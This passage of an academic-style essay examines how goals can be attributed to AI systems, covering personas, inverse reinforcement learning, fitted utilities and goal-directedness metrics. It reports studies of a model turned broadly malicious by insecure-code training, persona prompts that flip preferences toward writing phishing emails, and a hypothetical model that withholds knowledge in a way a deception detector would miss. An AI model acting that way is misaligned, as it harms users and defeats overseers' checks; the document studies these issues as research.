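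Kagan and colleagues' classes need a boundary too, and they accept that boundaries can be fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another. Suppose a thermostat turns a heater off at 21 degrees and back on at 19. At 20 degrees, whether the heater should be on depends on whether it was already on, so something has to store that fact. If the wall unit stores it, the unit has a memory. If a switch inside the heater stores it, the wall unit has no memory, but the unit and heater together have one. Whether each system has a memory is an objective fact, but we still have to say which system we mean.

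### Which part of a language model has the goal?

People who attribute a goal to a chatbot rarely say what exactly has it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what has the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires that we seem to encounter in a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe his main candidates:

- The model is the abstract function that the network's design and weights define. Chalmers rejects it partly because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently in different conversations to have a coherent character.
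- A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model. But a server in New York may process one message and a server in Texas the next, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.
- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. But some services switch between models during a conversation.
- A thread is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before.

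Chalmers favours the thread, which lasts for the whole conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models introduces a new mind. They describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab ...". Before it wrote the line's first word, its activations represented "rabbit", and this representation steered the line toward that ending.

If another model had taken over after the words "His hunger", it would have received the text but not the stored activations that carried the plan, and it might have ended the line with "habit". If plans belong to the thread, one individual would have changed its plan halfway through the line, but if they belong to the virtual instance, there would have been two individuals, each with its own plan.

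### The characters that a model plays

A goal could also belong to a character that the model produces. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described language models as playing roles, much as an actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024), Shanahan describes a model as playing a distribution of characters at once. This view might suggest that nothing in a language model lasts long enough to have goals of its own, because the model only plays characters and the characters are temporary.

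Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. They think it makes sense to attribute goals to the Assistant even if it doesn't make sense to attribute them to the network.

This would explain why a model that researchers trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common as tasks, but a malicious character might do both. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model learned to write much the same code but didn't become malicious in general, perhaps because writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest a malicious character.

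Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside the language model Gemma-3-27B. They had it choose between many pairs of tasks, calculated from its choices how much it favoured each task, and found a direction in its activation space that predicted these scores. The direction also affects the model's choices. Pushing the activations for the first task up along it and those for the second down, or the reverse, moved the chance of choosing the first task between about 1% and 99%.

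Gilg and colleagues then compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics. Under the default Assistant, activations along the direction were on average 4.52 lower for the harmful tasks than for the harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, activations were 1.15 higher for the harmful tasks. A separate text-reading model, trained to predict the same preferences, scored the harmful tasks lower in both cases. This suggests that the reversal in Gemma reflects more than the wording of the conversations.

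Suppose that Gemma, offered a choice between writing a poem and writing a phishing email, chooses the poem. The user then tells it to play an evil character, and it chooses the email. What we say was wanted depends on the bearer:

| Bearer | Attributed goal |
|---|---|
| The weights | Neither task in itself, but perhaps to do what the current character would do |
| The conversation | First to write the poem, then to write the email |
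| The Assistant | To write the poem |
| The evil character | To write the email |

All four descriptions fit the same text and activations, and we can translate between some of them. If we know what each character prefers and when the model is playing it, we can work out which goals the conversation will seem to have at each point. What we say has the goal still affects what people will expect. Someone who hears that "the model" wants to write phishing emails may expect this in every conversation, but the evil character's goal should matter only where something brings out that character.

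We can translate in this way only if we can tell the characters apart. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that each lasting character occupies its own region of activation space, and that a model tends to settle into these regions and is hard to move out of them. They find partial evidence for three: the Assistant, an evil character, and one that claims to be conscious. They cite a study of 275 roles in which four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in one model. This shows that the space is simple, but not that the regions have clear edges. If characters shade into one another, the number of bearers depends on where someone draws the lines between them.

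*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) places characters in a conversational workspace that the user and the model share. It argues that a character has a mind if its behaviour shows psychological patterns that let us predict that behaviour accurately and robustly. On this view, a boundary around the network alone could leave out part of the thing that has the goal.

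### Goals that belong to no character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant, the character the network plays. On one extreme view, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. On the opposite view, the network has no goals of its own and simply runs the Assistant, like an operating system running a program.

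The evidence is mixed on whether a model's preferences belong to the network or only to the Assistant character. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would calculate a probability involving dice, and if it landed tails, Claude would help poison a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore seem to affect text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. This could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits leak into the other characters it simulates. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference shared by all of a model's characters and found no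 clear sign of one.

A network could also fall between these extremes and have only a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up.

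If the system switches to Bob, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice isn't speaking. But the system as a whole still withholds information it would use to answer other questions. A detector that looked for a character who believes one thing and says another would miss this.

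## Does behaviour settle what a policy is pursuing?

Suppose we have decided that a goal belongs to a particular policy, and we can watch what that policy does in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number for each step an agent can take, and training searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and searches for the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using it to teach machines by example and to find out what natural systems optimise. They also described its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

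### Many rewards for one policy

A robot starts in a hall, goes to either the lab or the shop, and then goes to the exit. It earns 10 for the step from the lab to the exit and 4 for the step from the hall to the shop. Rewards at the second step count for only 0.9 of their value, since these models usually discount later rewards. Going through the lab is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going through the shop is worth 4, so a rational robot goes through the lab. Three other reward functions fit the same behaviour:

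| Reward function | Hall to lab | Lab to exit | Hall to shop | Shop to exit | Total via lab | Total via shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| All zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | 0 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Shaped | −9 | 20 | 13 | −10 | 9 | 4 |

Doubling every reward just changes the units. The all-zero reward fits the robot's behaviour because it makes every route equally good, but for the same reason it would also fit a robot that went through the shop. Ng and Russell proposed avoiding such answers by choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This heuristic is sensible, but the robot might in fact have only a slight preference between routes.

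The last row is an example of reward shaping. We give each place a number Φ, called its potential, and add to the reward for each step

γΦ(next place) − Φ(present place),

where γ is the discount, here 0.9. The table uses a potential of −10 for the lab, 10 for the shop and 0 for the hall and exit. The step from the hall to the lab then gains 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9, and the step from the lab to the exit gains 0 − (−10) = 10. After discounting, these cancel out. Someone who looked only at the first step would think that the robot hated the lab and loved the shop, yet the best route is still through the lab. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping never changes which policy is best, and that any other added term might, unless we know more about the environment.

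Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions can fit the data equally well even when the data is unlimited. This ambiguity is often harmless. If we want a reward function only to compute the best policy, any function with the same best policies will do.

An agent's mistakes can narrow the range further. Researchers often assume that an agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the option's value. With the original rewards, the robot would then go through the lab about 99.3% of the time. It would do so 50% of the time with the all-zero reward and about 99.995% of the time with doubled rewards, so we could rule out both by watching for long enough. The shaped rewards would still give 99.3%. *A Lecture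 Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result, which goes back to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), that an agent's behaviour determines its reward up to shaping if we know exactly how its noise works. Without knowing that, we couldn't rule out doubled rewards, because a robot that had them but was also twice as noisy would go through the lab 99.3% of the time too.

### A planner and a reward

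People aren't just noisy. They forget, procrastinate and misjudge risks in systematic ways, so what they do depends on how they plan as well as on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat these as two separate unknowns. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π:

p(R) = π.

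The planner p contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. We observe the policy π and want to recover the reward function R, but we don't know p.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that returns the same policy whatever reward function it is given. So we could say that the robot wants above all to visit the shop, but has a planner that sends it to the lab regardless.

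A less contrived rival is a perfectly anti-rational agent with the opposite reward, −R. Under −R, the route through the lab is worth −9 and the route through the shop is worth −4. A robot that always takes the worst route under its own reward therefore goes through the lab, as the rational robot does. The two robots would also choose the same route in any other building, because whatever is best under R is worst under −R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so there is no further behaviour to discover.

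A machine built to help people get what they want would work against them if it inferred −R instead of R, even though it would predict their actions perfectly.

### Does simplicity favour the intended pair?

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and argue that it doesn't help:

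1. We can get the policy from any pair that fits by running the planner on the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. Given the policy, a few lines of code are enough to build a degenerate pair. One combines the all-zero reward with a planner that follows the policy regardless. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
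3. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Every pair (p, R) has an opposite, (−p, −R), which needs little more than two minus signs.

The reward for doing whatever the policy does is much like the goal that McGregor and colleagues' theorem gives a doorbell.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider right for a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the size of every bias and account for why, for example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It also has to settle which choices count as biased. People disagree about this between and within cultures, and even with their own earlier answers.

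The conjecture may not hold for machines. If a chess program searches for winning moves, "search" and "win" may together be the shortest description of its policy. But the second step still applies, because turning that program into a planner that ignores its reward takes only a few more lines of code. The intended pair would be at best slightly simpler than its rivals.

How much a slight difference matters depends on the language in which we measure simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that one could invent a programming language that gave the intended pair the code "0" and every other pair an extremely long code. Their result applies to languages they call reasonable, in which operations such as negating a reward or applying a planner to it add at most some small constant to a program's length.

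But even a small constant can have a large effect. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's chances. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the intended pair would be about a thousand times as likely as its opposite. However, which pair needs the minus signs can depend on the language's vocabulary rather than on the agent. Some languages might have a built-in command for maximising and define minimising in terms of it, while others might do the reverse. Some might have a short word for pleasure and define pain as its negative.

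Changing the measure doesn't help much either. Counting running time as well as length would penalise the planner that checks every action against the policy, because it is slow, but the planner that simply follows the policy is as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the simplest degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that other degenerate pairs could divide the complexity between the two in any proportion.

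### What would separate the pairs?

Varying the environment removes some of the ambiguity. Moving the coin in CoinRun distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", and Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks narrowed down the possible rewards. But these results take the planner as given. If the planner can vary too, the anti-rational pair still fits the behaviour in every new environment. The agent's world model may also be unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much uncertainty about that model remains after observing behaviour, and which actions the agent might therefore take in new conditions.

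We can learn more by intervening on the agent, depending on where we intervene. Telling the robot that the lab is closed only puts it in another situation, which a full description of the policy already covers. Writing a new reward function into the robot would be more informative. If the robot then sought out whatever we had rewarded, we could conclude that its planner was a maximiser. But to draw that conclusion, we would have to assume that we knew which part of the robot held the reward, and whether high numbers there stood for things to seek or things to avoid.

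In practice, researchers usually assume bounded rationality, and they are open that it is an assumption. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had language models play three games in which individual and shared interests conflict. From the models' choices, they jointly estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and how it fell short of perfect planning. The shortcomings they allowed for were discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating earlier actions and choosing inconsistently. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, which is some evidence that they capture more than the details of a single game. But the list of shortcomings doesn't include a tendency to choose whatever one likes least, so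 the method excludes the anti-rational pair by assumption.

*IR³* (2026) makes a stronger assumption to recover a reward from a fine-tuned language model. It assumes that the reward for a response is the logarithm of the factor by which tuning changed the response's probability, plus a constant for each prompt. The same formula would also give a reward for a model with randomly altered weights, as long as the original and altered models could produce the same responses. The recovered reward therefore describes how the model changed, and we need other evidence to conclude that the model is pursuing anything.

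People make assumptions of this kind all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they haven't learned from observation. One might be that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean wanting to fail. We have some reason to trust such assumptions when we apply them to other people, who are built much as we are, but less reason when we apply them to a network.

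### Alice's poker hand

The remaining option is to look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they will compare hands and the winner will take the money. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other.

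We could look at her algorithm to find out whether she wants money or Bob. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she seems to want money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* 50%, she seems to want Bob.

This reading holds only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. Armstrong and Mindermann chose the variable names themselves, but in a brain or a trained network we would need a mapping to identify the variables. Inspection gives us evidence that behaviour can't, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem means we have to assume some limit on the mapping before we can use that evidence.

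The preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma predicts the utilities they estimated from the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.87 on 1,000 tasks they hadn't used to find it. It also predicted how the model's choices would shift when they added an instruction such as "you adore cheese" (a correlation of about 0.95). Pushing activations along the direction changes what Gemma chooses, so the direction is more than a by-product of the choice. But it also separates true statements from false ones, which suggests that it may represent something broader than what the model wants, such as whether something is good or fitting in the context.

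### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), is the best-known attempt to infer a language model's values from its choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they preferred, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

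To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)),

where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution, not a potential. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by as much as the square root, it is 84%.

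The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They concluded that value systems had emerged "in a meaningful sense".

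They also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this ratio by fitting a curve to GPT-4o's utilities for different numbers of lives in each country, not by asking it to make the trade.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

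Mazeika and colleagues had also considered indifference. Models sometimes answer "A" whichever outcome comes first, and averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 preference. This corrects for a habit of choosing one letter, but not for a model that values lives equally and breaks ties by some irrelevant association with a country's name. We can describe GPT-4o as valuing lives unequally and hiding this when a neutral answer is available, or as valuing them equally and guessing when it isn't. Each description pairs a planner with a reward, and both fit the answers on both scales.

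Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such utilities affect anything besides the choices used to measure them. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations as competition entries, with the sponsor funding a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared work for an outcome the model had ranked high with work for one it had ranked low.

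| What differed between the prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other two show that the models could have done better or worse work and that the promised outcome could affect it. Together, the results are strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as general motives. A model might still prefer one of the outcomes but have a planner that doesn't connect it with the quality of an essay. But if we defend the utilities this way, we can no longer use them to predict what the model will do.

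Choices with some consequence for the model may be better evidence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). This trend is partly due to weaker models' tendency to favour the first or second option. For choices between work tasks, the trend was no longer clear once the researchers excluded the models with the strongest tendency to do this.

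Wang and colleagues looked at what models write when free to write anything, and worked backwards to create what they call leisure questions. Almost all the models preferred these questions. We could say that the models enjoy leisure, that they like abstract topics, or that they choose whatever they are most likely to write anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could cause the preferences. Further experiments could separate some of these descriptions, for example by offering abstract questions whose answers the models are unlikely to write.

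### A hidden fact or no fact?

Armstrong and Mindermann write of a "true decomposition", as though each person had one real planner-reward pair that we can't identify from behaviour. They also compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is, which suggests that no observation would be enough to identify the pair.

If a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, as Dennett thinks, there may be nothing to find beyond that pattern. Two pairs that produce the same policy always give the same predictions about what the agent will do, unlike Jones's and Brown's accounts of Ella. We can convert one pair into its opposite by changing both signs, much as we convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. Engineers do this whenever they describe maximising a reward as minimising a loss.

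The sign of R does matter once someone separates the reward from the planner. A machine needs the right R to help people, whatever planner they use. Likewise, to predict what a model will do when it gets better at planning, we need to know what would stay the same. We can find this out for some systems. For example, we can give a chess program a deeper search without changing how it scores positions, and see whether it wins more often. If it does, the program has parts that correspond to a planner and a reward, and its behaviour was ambiguous only because we didn't know about them.

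A network whose behaviour comes from many small tendencies may have no such parts. Nothing in it would then count as its planning, so there would be no fact about what it would pursue if its planning alone improved. The agent that ran past the coin could be a mixed case. Someone looking inside it for a reward might find two candidates, because each of its two components had learned a different stand-in for the coin.

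## Do tests of goal-directedness detect something in the model?

Even if we can't work out which goal a policy is pursuing, we can choose a goal and test how well it accounts for what the policy does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, turns this idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it is maximising a given utility function, perhaps with mistakes. A utility function gives each outcome a number, much as a reward function does. The measure builds on Dennett's view that we can attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

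### Better than chance

A mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it moves left or right. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

A mouse that sometimes goes the wrong way may still be after the cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues compare the real mouse with a range of imaginary ones, from very unreliable to perfect. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

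MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ].

The maximum is over the imaginary policies π′, and the sum is over the system's decisions D. n is the number of options in each decision, and E_π is the average over what the real system does. Each term compares the probability that an imaginary policy gives to the actual decision with the probability of guessing it by chance.

If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the imaginary mouse that predicts it best does so 80% of the time too. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

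0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.28 bits.

| What the mouse does | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes toward it | 1 bit |
| Goes toward it 80% of the time | 0.28 bits |
| Moves at random | 0 bits |
| Always goes away from it | 1 bit |

The result in the last row arises because the imaginary mice include some that seek the lowest utility. MacDermott and colleagues reason that a mouse is unlikely to avoid the cheese every time by accident, but they add that one can instead give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance. As in inverse reinforcement learning, a goal and its opposite fit the same behaviour.

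A mouse that faces ten such choices can score up to 10 bits. The score therefore measures how much evidence the behaviour gives that the system is pursuing the goal, not how strongly the system wants it.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrated this on a larger grid, where an agent had to reach a goal at the end of a row without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and used an optimal policy each time. As the goal became easier to reach, the score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have done well by luck. They also searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, and the score for that function stayed higher. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the one it was designed to optimize.

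The result also depends on which outcomes we consider. If we allow utility functions over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, just as the doorbell was perfectly rational given suitable beliefs. Scoring a language model on the goal of writing whatever it writes would therefore be pointless. If a system is pursuing something we didn't think to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also covers only the situations in which we measure it. The CoinRun agent, for example, would presumably have scored highly for getting the coin on the original levels.

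### Empty mazes, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such scores can't be objective measures of a system, and they test the definition on some odd cases. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every policy is equally good because none can get it cheese, and they infer that wandering at random would be indistinguishable from pursuing cheese.

But the formula doesn't measure whether a policy is optimal. If every choice has the same utility, the most random way to achieve that utility is to choose each direction half the time. This predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance, so every policy scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any utility it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true, but it means only that a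 mouse's behaviour where there is no cheese isn't evidence of whether it wants cheese. A mouse that loved cheese would also score 0 there, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a system lacks the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the mouse with a stone that supposedly craves cheese. If we say the stone has only one option, a random guess would already predict its behavior perfectly. If we say it has two options that make no difference, it is in the same position as the mouse without cheese. The stone scores 0 either way, and they accept that the general result may deal with this case.

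In the black hole example, the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, so it always scores 0 if the utility depends only on whether it ends up there. But if the utility can also depend on the side from which the mouse enters, a mouse that always goes left scores 1 bit for entering on that side. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that whether the mouse is goal-directed depends on our ontology, meaning what we assume the situation contains.

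This seems to show only that a goal-directedness score needs a stated utility function, just as a speed needs a stated frame of reference. If one person scores the mouse 0 and another scores it 1, they have used different utility functions, and each could check the other's calculation.

This answer works less well for the grain of a goal, because people usually want to know which utility function to use. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain time, or whether a mouse that wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with legal ownership of it. On the grid with the cliff, a narrower goal scored higher than the intended one. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an intermediate state accounts for everything that connects a system's choices to some later outcome, the system scores at least as high for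 the intermediate state as for the outcome. A mouse that eats only to stop being hungry would therefore score at least as high for eating, which is the means, as for relieving its hunger, which is the end.

If no experiment can distinguish between the candidate descriptions, there may be no fact about which is right, but that is true of people as well. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and realises they have left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on a flat surface somewhere, but they do believe it is at home. Similarly, a goal can be vague in its details without being a matter of opinion.

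In the last case, two mice want the same cheese, and each takes the other's choice into account. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a causal model of the two mice contains a loop, which the standard method doesn't allow. Game theory has methods for handling the loop, but they require assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

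That makes goal-directedness hard to calculate, but not subjective. We could also hold one mouse's policy fixed and score the other against it. The score would then be relative to the first mouse's behavior, not to an observer.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using these scores as practical tools, as long as people state the assumptions behind them and apply them in suitable settings. The disagreement is therefore smaller than their paper's title suggests.

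### Unable or unwilling

A mouse with a blocked nose would score poorly for getting the cheese however much it wanted it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate willingness from ability. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has to achieve the goal it has been given:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its abilities − random performance).

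Suppose a model has to build a tall tower out of two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. The model measures blocks well enough to average 18 cm, but it actually averages 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that was worse at measuring could still score 1 by fully using the ability it had. Unlike MEG, this score is negative for a model that does worse than chance. For the stone, the score would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

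It is hard to find out what a model could do if it tried, so Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In the tower task, each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model can measure it any number of times, with a typical error of 10% each time. The researchers first asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding similar errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks with the highest estimates. This gave the performance they would expect if the model measured as carefully in the full task as it had when estimating a single block.

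The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to a given plan, but did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

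The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which Everitt and colleagues say suggests that goal-directedness is "an intrinsic and somewhat task-independent property of models". The consistency is good evidence that the score reflects some lasting tendency in each model. A perfect copy of a model would share that tendency, so it could well be intrinsic. But all four tasks involve stacking blocks and share many parts, so we don't yet know how far the tendency extends beyond them.

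It is also unclear whether the tendency is a lack of willingness. The models' records showed that they nearly always understood how to approach a task, which counts against simple confusion. Everitt and colleagues also checked that the longer text of the larger tasks didn't explain the decline. But training may have given the models a competing aim, such as keeping their answers short. A model could also be bad at remembering to use a skill while busy with something else, which would be a planning fault. The separate tests give independent evidence about part of the planner that behaviour on the whole task could not, but they don't show that any remaining shortfall must come from motivation.

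### What would an internal test have to find?

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says that researchers looking inside a system would ideally get a "thought log", a running list of what the system believes, wants and considers likely. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to a certain square will probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

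A list of the concepts active in a system would not be enough to identify its goals. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could belong to the thought "kill humans" or to "don't kill humans". Even a complete thought could be something the system believes, wants or is only supposing, and it matters whether the system believes that a war has started or wants one to start.

The usual tool is a probe trained on a network's activations. With a network that plays Othello, researchers know the true state of the board, so they can train a probe to detect whether a given square holds a black piece. They can then alter the activations until the probe's output changes to white, and check whether the network's moves change to match. Chalmers thinks a matching change is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone.

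He sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals. Researchers can check a belief about the board by looking at the board, but to train a probe for goals they would need independent information about the system's goals. Gilg and colleagues used Gemma's choices to train their probe, which is one way to get such information, but the probe's labels are only as accurate as the inference from choices to preferences.

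### Sparse training and lost taxis

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid this by labelling each policy according to how it was produced. When rewards are sparse, so that only a few situations earn any, doing well requires looking far ahead. They therefore count a policy as goal-directed to the extent that it is more likely to come from optimising a random sparse reward than from a less demanding process, such as optimising a dense reward or choosing actions at random. A classifier can estimate the ratio of these two likelihoods. If it gives a policy a 75% probability of having come from the sparse process, and both processes were equally common in its training examples, the score is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

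To apply the idea to language models, they trained copies of Llama-2-7B on written solutions to maths problems. The loss came from one randomly chosen token (a word or piece of a word) per text in the sparse version, and from every token in the dense version. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their activations. On models trained on a different set of maths problems, the classifier still ranked the sparse and dense versions in the right order, and it placed models whose loss came from ten tokens per text between them. Its accuracy on the dense version of these models was over 70%.

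The classifier clearly detected something, but there is little reason to think it was goal-directedness. Both versions were learning to predict the same kind of text, and nobody had independent evidence that either had more of a goal than the other. A model that learns from one token at a time gets a much weaker and noisier training signal, and the classifier could have been detecting traces of that. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier might have overfitted to the training process.

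Xu and Rivera also report that similar classifiers failed a check. They had trained these classifiers on policies for a simple game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. They then changed 70 to 80 of the actions in some competent policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A measure of goal-directedness should presumably have dropped, but the ratings stayed about the same. They suggest that these classifiers may have been measuring how often the taxi stayed where it was.

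Rajcic and Søgaard got the opposite result. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained a probe to predict a network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

That conclusion seems too strong. If we ran each network on examples of both tasks, we could probably tell which one it had learned, and only its weights determine how it would do. So the weights probably contain the information in a form the probe couldn't read. The result is a reason not to expect every network to store a goal in the same way, but a researcher could still find how a particular network stores it.

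They also object that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, so we couldn't tell from its head alone that it was after cheese. Chalmers answers this kind of worry by describing what the system represents in terms that don't depend on its surroundings, such as "the yellow stuff around here". If we need to know what the yellow stuff is, we can look at both the mouse and its surroundings. The full goal would then depend on how the mouse is related to its surroundings, but not on an observer.

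### A map of where the goal is

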